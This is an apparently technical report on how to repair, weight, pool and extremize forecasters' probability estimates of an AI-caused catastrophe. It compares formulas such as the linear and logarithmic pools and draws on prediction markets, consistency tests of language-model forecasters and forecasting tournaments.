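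The measure of distance matters more when probabilities are small. If one crowd gives extinction a 1% chance and another gives catastrophe 0.01%, least squares moves both to about 0.5%, fifty times the second crowd's figure. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) instead considers KL-divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that depends on which one comes first. Minimizing the divergence from the repaired figures to the stated ones moves both to about 0.1%, while minimizing it in the other direction gives the same 0.5% as least squares.

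### Giving consistent people more weight

The amount by which a person's answers must change to become consistent also shows how badly they conflict. Coherence weighting gives more influence to people whose answers need less change. It doesn't require a record of past forecasts, which is an advantage for questions about extinction, where no such record can exist.

*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang and colleagues, 2011) tested weighting schemes on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. Weighting the estimates while making them consistent gave significantly more accurate results than making them consistent without weights. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues) later reanalysed two sets of experiments to see when the method works.

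In one set, 58 psychology students estimated the probability that statements on 60 topics were true. The statements on one topic included that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two. Coherence weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weights. In the other set, 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, and the largest reduction was 38%. Both figures come from the best of many combinations of formula, setting and group size, so a government choosing one combination in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

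The method worked better with the students when the related statements were far apart. People who see such statements together can make their answers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. When the statements are sixty questions apart, it is mostly people who know the facts whose answers still add up. Consistency on other topics was a much weaker guide to accuracy and barely helped among students who had seen the related statements together. The turtle experiments also included four people who answered 50% to everything. Their answers looked perfectly consistent, so under the strictest weighting they sometimes counted as the best judges.

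Both problems are serious for AI risk. Some students knew the answer about Armstrong, but nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The method would also give full weight both to a person who answers 0% to every question about catastrophe and to a person who answers 99%, because each is perfectly consistent.

Weighting people by their consistency barely reduces the influence of those who contradict themselves about small probabilities. One formula that Collins and colleagues tested gives each person a weight of *e*^(−*βd*), where *d* is the distance from their answers to the nearest consistent ones and *β* sets how heavily inconsistency is penalized. With *β* at 10, someone who gives a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2030 but 30% by 2050 gets a weight of 0.49. Someone who says 4% and 3% is proportionally just as inconsistent, but gets 0.93. This formula would therefore usually give people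 nearly equal weights when they estimate the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Arbitrage between linked markets

In prediction markets, traders can profit by removing inconsistencies. If the two crowds' forecasts were market prices, a trader could pay 3 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the catastrophe happens by 2050, and 96 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't happen by 2030. At least one of the shares must pay, so the trader gets at least a dollar for 99 cents. This is arbitrage, a set of trades that makes a profit whatever happens. As traders buy the shares, they push the prices towards consistency. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) describes the same opportunity between a market on who wins an election and another on the winning margin.

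But the trader may have to wait until the end of 2030 to earn that cent. At 4% interest, the same 99 cents would earn about 17 cents over four years, so few people would make the trade unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found evidence that this kind of delay matters. On Polymarket, many questions have several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A trader who holds "no" shares on several outcomes can exchange them at once for cash and "yes" shares on the others. "Yes" shares can't be exchanged this way, so a trader who buys a full set of them for less than a dollar normally has to wait for the result to collect the profit. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 2,098 episodes of mispricing on the "yes" side and 36 on the "no"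 side. They also estimated that arbitrage in earlier trading made about $1.12 million in profit, 97% of it through the exchange of "no" shares.

The profit figure depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues estimated $29 million from mutually exclusive outcomes in one year, while Gebele and colleagues, using a stricter definition, estimated $291,424 for the same year. The contrast between "yes" and "no" shares is more informative because it suggests that arbitrage keeps prices consistent when traders can get their money back quickly, which they can't do with questions about 2050.

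### Consistency tests for AI forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used arbitrage to test language models. It gave them sets of logically related questions and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting at the models' probabilities. A model failed if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, failed more than half the time on pairs of an event and its opposite. On pairs where one event implies another, as extinction implies catastrophe, it failed 18% to 27% of the time.

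Later results depend on how the researchers asked the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency in most models' estimates for possible outcomes of the same event. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared asking related questions in separate chats with asking them all in one. In separate chats, the three models tested mostly broke the rules more than half the time. In a single chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 10% of the time. An agency that wants consistent numbers from a model should therefore ask for them together. Separate chats are a better test of whether the model's estimates are stable, for much the same reason that spacing out the questions worked with the students.

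More consistent models tend to be more accurate. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, inconsistency on conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. This is partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. For the rule that conditional forecasts must average to the unconditional one, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11.

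Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions, repaired contradictions among its answers, and returned the corrected answer to the original question. This made it more consistent on the rules they targeted, but not reliably more accurate. The result doesn't contradict the guarantee for repaired forecasts, which applies to the whole set of questions rather than to any single one. Training for accuracy looks more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which training a model on the outcomes of real events also made it more consistent, although consistency wasn't a target.

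### When to leave a contradiction alone

Automatically adjusting inconsistent estimates is reasonable when the questions are clear and the contradictions are small enough to be noise. A large contradiction may mean that a question is badly written. The AI Impacts survey produced a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the narrower case of the same outcome through loss of control. Adjusting both to 7.5% would hide the possible effect of the wording. The organisers would learn more by showing the same people both questions and asking them to explain any difference in their answers.

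## Which formula should combine the estimates?

People whose own estimates are consistent can still disagree widely with each other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that at the start of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median member of the concerned group gave 25%. The final medians were 0.12% and 20%, but the starting figures make the arithmetic easier. An official who trusts both groups equally could combine the starting figures into 12.6% or 1.8%, depending on the formula.

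### Four ways to pool

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. If *n* people give probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and their weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ add up to 1, the linear pool is

*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

With equal weights, the pair gives (0.1% + 25%)/2, or 12.55%.

The logarithmic pool is the weighted average of the log-odds, turned back into a probability. The pooled log-odds are

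*w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)).

The log-odds of 0.1% and 25% are −6.91 and −1.10, and their average is −4.00, which is odds of about 1 to 55, or a probability of 1.8%. With equal weights, multiplying the *n* odds together and taking the *n*th root gives the same answer, so many forecasters call this formula the geometric mean of the odds.

For an even number of estimates, the median is the average of the middle two. A trimmed mean leaves out the *k* lowest and *k* highest estimates and averages the others. With the estimates in ascending order, it is

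(*p*ₖ₊₁ + … + *p*ₙ₋ₖ)/(*n* − 2*k*).

With only two estimates, the median and the trimmed mean equal the linear pool, so comparing the formulas requires more estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues list the final estimates of all 22 participants, which range from one in a million to 55%. The table shows the result of each formula when these estimates are weighted equally.

| Formula | All 22 people | Without the two lowest | Without the two highest |
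|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 11.9% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean (*k* = 2) | 9.6% | 10.7% | 7.0% |
| Median | 2.2% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The median falls between the sceptics' highest estimate, 2%, and the concerned group's lowest, 2.4%, because the organisers recruited eleven people for each side. A median protects well against one person's wild guess, but when a group consists of two camps, it depends heavily on how many people the organisers recruit from each.

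### Why the results are so far apart

The linear pool, which averages probabilities, depends almost entirely on the high estimates. If the sceptics had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would have fallen only from 12.55% to 12.50%, while the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 1.8% to 0.18%. If the concerned group had doubled its estimate to 50%, the linear pool would have doubled, but the logarithmic pool would have risen only to 3.1%.

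One person who answers 0% forces the logarithmic pool to zero, whatever everyone else says, because a probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. Organisers who use this formula have to drop such answers or replace them with a small number. With only two forecasters, replacing a zero with 0.001% instead of 0.1% makes the result ten times smaller.

This sensitivity is useful if low estimates reflect real knowledge. *Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives the example of a coin tossed twice. Two people initially agree on the probabilities of the four possible sequences. One then sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Their combined evidence shows that the sequence was heads then tails, and the logarithmic pool gives that sequence 100%. The linear pool gives it only a third and gives the rest to sequences that one of them has ruled out.

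Nobody has seen comparable evidence that rules out an AI catastrophe. Two participants ended at one in a million, and one of them admitted to choosing the number of zeros with "very little in the way of logic". Each extra zero that one of the 22 people added to the denominator would cut the group's logarithmic pool by about a tenth but barely change the linear pool.

### What each formula preserves

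Under the linear pool, the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave that event, not on how the other outcomes are grouped. The logarithmic pool lacks this property when there are more than two outcomes. With two people, it multiplies their probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. As Pettigrew and Weisberg point out, someone must therefore choose a list of outcomes before using the formula.

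Suppose the official splits "no catastrophe" into two outcomes. The sceptic gives 0.1% to catastrophe, 9.9% to powerful AI without a catastrophe and 90% to no powerful AI. The concerned forecaster gives the same three outcomes 25%, 65% and 10%. The probability of catastrophe in the logarithmic pool rises from 1.8% to 2.8%, although neither person has changed their estimate of it. In the linear pool it is still 12.55%.

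The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If forecasters agree on how strong some new evidence is, the pool gives the same result whether they update on it before or after pooling. To update, a forecaster multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose both forecasters agree that this ratio is 10. The sceptic's 0.1% rises to 1%, and the concerned forecaster's 25% rises to 77%. The logarithmic pool gives 15.4% in either order, while the linear pool gives 39% if they update first and 59% if they pool first.

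Defenders of the linear pool reply that the concerned forecaster, who thought the evidence 3.2 times as likely as the sceptic did, should arguably gain influence once it appears. If the official raises that forecaster's weight accordingly, from 50% to 76%, the linear pool is 59% in either order. On this view, keeping the weights equal ignores how well each forecaster predicted the evidence.

Pettigrew and Weisberg also question the argument from external Bayesianity because the logarithmic pool combines people's starting assumptions as well as the evidence they have gathered since. Someone may want to learn from a colleague's observations without being influenced by the colleague's assumptions.

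No ordinary rule has both advantages. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, a rule must be a linear pool if the combined probability of each event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event and is zero whenever all of theirs are zero. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) describes linear pooling as a canonical solution in this line of research. But a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if it gives one forecaster all the weight and ignores the others.

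The conflict doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question, because the logarithmic pool then also depends only on people's probabilities for that event. It does arise when the official wants several related figures. Pooling the three outcomes in the earlier example one at a time gives 1.8% for catastrophe, 31% for powerful AI without a catastrophe and 50% for no powerful AI, which add up to 83% instead of 100%.

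Both formulas can also give slightly different answers when the official changes the unit of time. Suppose each person's estimate implies the same risk every year from 2023 to 2100. If the official converts both estimates to yearly probabilities, pools them and converts the result back, the linear pool rises from 12.6% to 13.4% and the logarithmic pool falls from 1.8% to 1.7%. These differences are too small to matter much here, but they are another reason not to report pooled estimates to a decimal place.

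### Tests on resolved questions

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared the formulas on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered. The logarithmic pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median. An extremized version, which moves the result further from 50%, did better still.

Resolved questions on Metaculus show a similar result. On 847 yes-or-no questions, the Brier score was 0.130 for the logarithmic pool, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the linear pool. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.116, 0.121 and 0.122, so weighting helped more than changing the formula. On the most recent 330 questions in a later comparison, the weighted logarithmic pool scored only 0.004 better than the weighted linear pool.

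In an older experiment, reported in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals* (1978), Seaver had eleven groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions. The two pools performed about equally well, but the individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the formulas usually give similar answers.

This is reasonable evidence for using the logarithmic pool on ordinary forecasting questions, but weak evidence for using it on a pair like 0.1% and 25%. The Metaculus comparison covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so it included no estimates as low as 0.1%.

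A forecasting platform could run a more relevant test by collecting resolved questions on which half the forecasters said about 0.1% and half said about 25%. Out of fifty such questions, the event would have happened in about six if the linear pool is right, and in about one if the logarithmic pool is right. The questions would have to concern much smaller events than extinction, and forecasters might disagree about them for different reasons than they disagree about AI risk.

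### Choosing a formula by its worst case

The right way to combine two estimates depends on the evidence behind them. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) describes two weather forecasters who know that it rains on 30% of days. Each sees a separate sign of rain and says 50%. Someone who knew all this would say 70%, because two independent signs are stronger evidence than one. If both forecasters had seen the same sign, the right answer would be 50%. All four formulas give 50% in both cases.

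Neyman (2024) makes a similar point about medical tests in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A patient with several positive results needs to know whether the tests tend to make the same mistakes, and often has no way to find out. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and each positive result multiplies the odds by ten. One positive result raises the probability to about 1%. A second raises it to 9% if the tests are independent, but leaves it at 1% if the second test repeats the errors of the first.

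The uncertainty is much larger for 0.1% and 25%. If both forecasters began with the same probability and then gathered independent evidence, the right way to combine their estimates is to add their log-odds and subtract the log-odds of the starting probability, which would otherwise count twice. If they started at 1%, the combined estimate is 3.2%. If they started at 10%, it is 0.3%. If they started at 0.1%, it is 25%, because only the forecaster who now says 25% found evidence that changed their estimate.

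Robust aggregation is a way to choose a formula without knowing any of this. Researchers specify a range of possible situations. In each one, they compare a formula's expected Brier score with the score of someone who knows exactly how the forecasters got their information. The difference is the formula's regret, and the best formula is the one whose largest regret is smallest. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) introduced the approach, mostly for two experts.

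Guo and colleagues treated the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the situation where the formula performs worst. For two experts with independent evidence, their algorithm found a formula with a worst-case regret of 0.0226, and no formula can get below 0.0225. This formula gives more extreme answers than earlier ones when both experts are nearly certain, for example when both say 10% or both say 90%.

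Chen and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which the outcome may remain uncertain even to someone who has all the evidence. Their formula multiplies each of the two experts' log-odds by 0.585 and adds the results, whereas an equally weighted logarithmic pool multiplies them by 0.5. The worst-case regret of their formula is 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for the linear pool, and no formula can get below 0.0234. Their formula combines estimates of 0.1% and 25% into 0.9%.

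The guarantee is too coarse to be much use here, even though the linear pool does clearly worse on it. Regret is the average squared distance between a formula's answer and the ideal one, so a regret of 0.0255 corresponds to a typical error of 16 percentage points. An official choosing between 1.8% and 12.6% needs much more precision than that. The 0.585 also comes from a worst case in which the experts say 21% or 87%, and there is no particular reason why the same number should suit a dispute over 0.1%.

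The results also assume that the experts' evidence is correlated only because it all depends on the truth. This is hard to defend, because AI researchers read many of the same papers. Chen and colleagues show that if there is no limit on how the evidence can overlap, the formula with the smallest worst-case regret gives 50% whatever the experts say, so a government could not use it.

In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) look for a combined forecast that is certain to be calibrated, provided that each expert's forecasts already are. To use their method, we would have to know how common each kind of case is and how often each expert gives each answer in that kind of case. A hospital could get this information from years of patient records, but nobody has it for AI catastrophes.

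### When forecasters hold rival theories

Neither past accuracy nor worst-case guarantees settle the choice, so the official has to consider what kind of disagreement this is. Suppose the two groups hold rival theories about AI, exactly one theory is right, and each has an even chance. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 25%, which is the linear pool's formula. Someone who gives the concerned group's theory an even chance can't consistently put the risk below 12.5%. To get the logarithmic pool's 1.8%, they would have to give that theory only about a 7% chance.

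The linear pool also works when the forecasts summarise equally large samples. If one inspector finds a fault in 1 of 1,000 machines and another finds faults in 250 of 1,000 others from the same factory, the overall rate is 251 in 2,000, or 12.55%, which is the average of their two rates. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that averaging two people's predictions about the next toss of a coin gives close to the right answer for the same reason. This helps less with AI risk, because no forecaster has a sample of worlds with advanced AI.

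A common reply to the argument from rival theories is that forecasters' estimates already allow for the possibility that the other side is right. The participants provide some evidence of this. One sceptic doubled an estimate because most other people had given higher ones. Another had been "hedging up" to about a hundred times the figure from a step-by-step calculation.

But hedging doesn't justify the lower number. Suppose a concerned forecaster's theory implies a 50% risk, and the forecaster says 25% to allow for the sceptics being right. An official who gives that theory an even chance should put the risk at 25% or more, which is higher than the linear pool.

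The better reply is that the participants don't hold two theories, one of which must be right. Rosenberg and colleagues found so much disagreement within each group that they doubted whether they were measuring only two sets of views. If each person has noticed something the others have missed, the situation is more like the two coin tosses, and the case for the logarithmic pool is stronger.

Both descriptions are partly right, so it makes sense to use both formulas. Members of the same group broadly share an outlook, so the logarithmic pool suits their final estimates. It gives 0.06% for the sceptics and 19.5% for the concerned group. The two groups disagree about more basic things, such as how far to trust long theoretical arguments, so the linear pool is the better way to combine these two figures. It gives 9.8% with equal weights and 2.0% if the official gives the concerned group a weight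 of only 10%, so the weights matter here about as much as the choice of formula.

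## Should the combined estimate be made more extreme?

When every forecaster gives the same probability, all four pools return that probability. This can be wrong if the forecasters relied on different evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip land heads, then estimate the chance that the next flip will too.

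Before anyone has seen a flip, the chance of *n* heads in a row is the average of *xⁿ* over all values of *x* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). This is 1/2 for one head, 1/3 for two and 1/4 for three. After one head, the chance of another is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, so both forecasters say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined answer should stay at 2/3. If they saw different flips, they have seen two heads in total, and the answer should be (1/4)/(1/3), or 3/4.

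Extremizing a pooled probability means moving it further from a chosen reference point to allow for evidence that the forecasters do not have in common. Raising 2/3 to 3/4 is an example, with 50% as the reference point.

Knowing that the forecasters saw different flips isn't enough to determine how far to move the combined estimate. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see a different flip of it land heads. Each gives a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. The two-headed coin is twice as likely to land heads, so each flip doubles the odds, from 1 to 2 and then to 4, which makes the combined probability 4/5. Two forecasts of 2/3 can therefore justify a combined estimate of 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, and the forecasts alone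 don't show which is right.

### The formula and the reasons for it

Let *L* be the pooled log-odds, *L*₀ the log-odds of the reference point and *d* the extremizing factor. The adjusted log-odds are

*L*₀ + *d*(*L* − *L*₀).

A factor above 1 extremizes the estimate, a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a factor between 0 and 1 moves it back towards the reference point, which is called anti-extremizing. If the reference point is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so the formula multiplies the pooled log-odds by *d*. A factor of about 1.6 then moves an estimate of 2/3 to 3/4, and a factor of 2 moves it to 4/5.

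In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons why a factor above 1 might help. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. Someone whose best estimate is 99% can err upwards by at most one point but downwards by up to 99, so the average of many such answers will be too low. This affects the linear pool but not the median, and arguably not the logarithmic pool.

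The second reason is that all forecasters know they lack some of the available information, so they give more cautious answers than their own evidence suggests. If everyone halves their log-odds for this reason, doubling the combined log-odds undoes it. Each answer may be well calibrated for what one person knows, but the group knows more than any one member.

### A factor from the number of forecasters

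Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that works reasonably well when nobody knows how much evidence the forecasters share. They assume that everyone starts from the same known estimate, which serves as the reference point. For *k* forecasters, their factor is

*d* = *k*(√(3*k*² − 3*k* + 1) − 2)/(*k*² − *k* − 1).

This gives 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.62 for ten and 1.72 for a hundred, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows. The factor is a compromise between 1, which is best if all the forecasters have the same evidence, and the best factor if each has a separate piece of the answer, which can be as high as *k*.

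Neyman and Roughgarden rate a method by the share of the possible improvement it is certain to achieve. The possible improvement is the amount by which someone with all the forecasters' evidence would reduce the squared error of the starting estimate. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 50% of this improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees 76%, the most any method can guarantee. With seven forecasters, the guarantee falls to 25% for averaging and 31% for averaging and then extremizing.

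These guarantees require the evidence to have diminishing returns, meaning each new piece is worth less to someone who already has the others. Suppose two people each see their own random digit, 0 or 1, and an event happens exactly when the digits differ. Each person forecasts 50%. The two digits together determine the answer, but no formula can recover it from the two forecasts. Similarly, one AI specialist might know that a model can plan a serious attack, and another that its safeguards don't work. Either fact alone might cause little worry, but the two together could cause a lot.

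The result also concerns averages of ordinary numbers, such as forecasts of economic growth, and applying it directly to probabilities can give impossible answers. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration had an average estimate of 11.9%. Moving that 1.68 times as far from 50%, using the factor for 22 people, gives minus 14%. Powell, Satopää and colleagues point out this problem in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* and work with log-odds instead. That keeps the answer between 0% and 100%, but Neyman and Roughgarden didn't prove their guarantee for log-odds.

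### What worked on past questions

Baron and colleagues calculated the best factors for 80 questions with two possible answers, from the first year of a forecasting tournament about international events. They used 50% as the reference point and grouped forecasters by how expert they said they were on each question.

| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
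| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert forecasters needed larger factors, as we would expect if they were more cautious. But Baron and colleagues chose each factor after the outcomes were known, to get the best score on those same questions, so somebody choosing a factor in advance should expect a smaller improvement. In later research they found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

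Extremizing also improved scores on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, applied to the log-odds with 50% as the reference point, lowered the Brier score of the recency-weighted logarithmic pool from 0.116 to 0.111. The score fell to 0.106 when the reference point was instead 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", though nobody could have known that exact share beforehand. The best extremized linear pool scored 0.112, almost the same as the best extremized logarithmic pool. Some of the logarithmic pool's advantage in ordinary comparisons may therefore come from giving more extreme answers.

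Extremizing gave almost no benefit on newer Metaculus questions. By the platform's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards, so there was much less to correct. In one comparison on recent questions, an extremized pool did slightly worse than the plain one. A second attempt with a smaller factor, 1.5, did slightly better. In a fairer test, the factor was chosen each time using the previous 100 questions, and over about 200 questions the extremized pool did almost exactly as well as the plain logarithmic pool.

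Metaculus has also published its own combined forecast, which extremizes and gives more weight to people with good records. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that this forecast usually beat the simpler community forecast, though perhaps by less when many people had answered. The comparison can't show whether the improvement came from the extremizing or the weighting.

None of these factors should be applied to AI forecasts without first being tested on them. At one point, the Metaculus community forecast had a Brier score of 0.126 across all questions but 0.237 on questions about AI, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Making such forecasts more extreme could easily make them worse.

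### The reference point for a rare event

Most of the tournament research extremizes forecasts away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue for extremizing away from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. If several forecasters with different evidence all say 40%, they have all found signs of rain, and the combined forecast should be higher than 40%. Extremizing the 40% forecast by a factor of 1.5 gives 62% when done from the base rate, but 35% when done from 50%.

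The choice matters much more for AI catastrophe. The table starts from 1.8%, which is the logarithmic pool of the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25%.

| Reference point | Extremized, factor 1.5 | Anti-extremized, factor 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.5% |

Moving the pooled estimate away from 50% gives 0.25%, while moving it away from 0.1% by the same factor gives about 7%. The results differ because the formula assumes different things about the forecasters' evidence in each case. Someone who started at 50% and now says 1.8% has found strong evidence that AI is safe, and colleagues with other evidence of safety should push the estimate lower. Someone who started at 0.1% has found evidence of danger, so the same reasoning pushes the estimate up. Oddly, an official who thinks such catastrophes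 have been rarer will therefore get a higher extremized estimate.

No agreed base rate exists for AI catastrophe, because people who disagree about the risk also disagree about which past events are comparable. An official can't use zero as the reference point either, since any factor above 1 would then make catastrophe certain.

One suggestion is to use well-calibrated generalists' forecasts as the reference point and move specialists' estimates further from them. Moving the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament away from the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 1.5 gives about 8%. But this assumes the superforecasters hadn't considered the experts' evidence. If they had considered it and found it weak, their disagreement would still push the estimate above the experts' 3%.

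There is a reasonable case for 50% as well. According to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, pooled forecasts tend to be too high for unlikely events and too low for near-certain ones. That would favour moving 1.8% down. A platform can check whether this is true of its own forecasters by fitting the formula

*a* + *dL*

to its resolved questions. This sets the factor and the reference point together, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a correction of this kind also improves forecasts by AI systems. But an official would have to assume that people who overestimate the chance of ordinary unlikely events also overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and there are no resolved catastrophe questions on which to check that.

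### When to move the estimate back

Shared evidence can make even a plain average too extreme. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts estimate the chance that a new borrower will default on a loan. Both start by treating every possible default rate as equally likely, which gives an estimate of 50%. Each has seen the records of two earlier borrowers, and they have one record in common. The first expert saw two defaults and estimates 75%. The second saw one default and one repaid loan and estimates 50%.

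The first expert saw only defaults, so the record both experts saw must be a default. Together, the experts have seen three borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so the right estimate is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. Their average is higher, at 62.5%, because it counts the shared default twice. If all four records had been different, three of the four borrowers would have defaulted and the right estimate would have been 67%, so the official should have made the average more extreme.

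But the official shouldn't always anti-extremize when the experts share some evidence. If both experts had said 75%, all three borrowers would have defaulted and the right answer would have been 80%. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that as forecasters share more of their evidence, the case for extremizing weakens and anti-extremizing is right in more situations. Anti-extremizing is also right when individual forecasts are overconfident.

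Their method was more accurate than existing methods on records of over a million US home loans, 8.5% of which defaulted, and about 73,000 used cars, 12.3% of which were defective. With so many outcomes, they could estimate both the base rate and how much the forecasts relied on the same information.

### How much evidence do AI forecasters share?

Information overlap is the extent to which forecasters rely on the same evidence. Satopää and colleagues give a rough way to turn it into a factor. Suppose *N* forecasters each use the same amount of evidence, and any two of them share a fraction *λ* of it. If the whole group has only a small part of the relevant evidence, the typical factor is about

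*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*).

For 22 people, the factor is 22 if they share no evidence, 1.9 if they share half of it, 1.3 if they share three-quarters and 1.1 if they share nine-tenths. These figures are only a guide, because the model uses 50% as the reference point and a scale slightly different from log-odds. Still, a large group doesn't justify a large factor if its members share most of their evidence.

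No one has measured *λ* for AI risk, but it is probably high because many forecasters read the same company reports, research papers and earlier surveys. They also see each other's numbers, in published surveys or between the rounds of a Delphi study, and some adjust their own. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with expertise and diversity, but to fall with collaboration, shared resources and the difficulty of the problem. AI catastrophe is very difficult to forecast, and forecasters share many of their sources, which are both reasons to extremize less.

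Suppose three specialists read the same report on a new model, and each raises their estimate of catastrophe from 1% to 3%. Extremizing the combined estimate away from 1% by a factor of 1.5 gives 5.1%, as if the specialists had more evidence than that one report. The combined estimate should still be 3%, and if the report turns out to be wrong, all three specialists will have to lower their estimates.

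Someone who favours extremizing could reply that such large disagreement shows that forecasters share little evidence. In Satopää and colleagues' model, people who use the same evidence give the same probability, so estimates of 0.1% and 25% must come from different evidence. Forecasters who read the same reports can still use different evidence, because people notice and use different parts of them.

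But the model also assumes that everyone starts from the same probability. Suppose the sceptic started at about 0.03% and the concerned forecaster at 10%, and the same report tripled the odds for both. They would now say 0.1% and 25%, but because they had the same evidence, there would be no reason to extremize. Different starting points probably explain a good part of the gap, given how much the two groups disagree about which kinds of argument to trust.

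Some forecasters have private evidence. An employee of an AI company may have seen tests of an unreleased model, and a virologist may know which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Organisers can ask such people to share what they know, as far as confidentiality allows, and then ask everyone to forecast again. Baron and colleagues also suggest asking each forecaster how much of the information available to others they have. The answers would be rough, but they would give organisers some evidence of how much the forecasters' information overlaps before they choose a factor.

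For AI catastrophe, it is better to leave the pooled estimate unchanged. The forecasters share much of their information, which is a reason not to use a large extremizing factor, and without an agreed reference point an official can't tell whether extremizing should raise or lower the estimate. Anti-extremizing has the same problem, since it turns 1.8% into 0.9% if the reference point is 0.1% and into 4.7% if it is 50%. For questions that resolve within a few years, such as those about AI progress, a panel can choose a factor using its own past forecasts and keep it only if it also improves later ones.

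## Whose forecasts should count for more?

Giving the concerned group half the weight instead of a tenth raises the combined estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from 2.0% to 9.8%. The usual argument for unequal weights is that people whose past forecasts were accurate deserve more trust. But an official weighing forecasts of extinction would have to judge accuracy from forecasts of smaller events over a few years.

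### What debate changed

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate or extinction risk in general. Hadshar's post mistakenly swaps these two numbers, since its own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, before the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, they read the arguments of another merged team. The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons.

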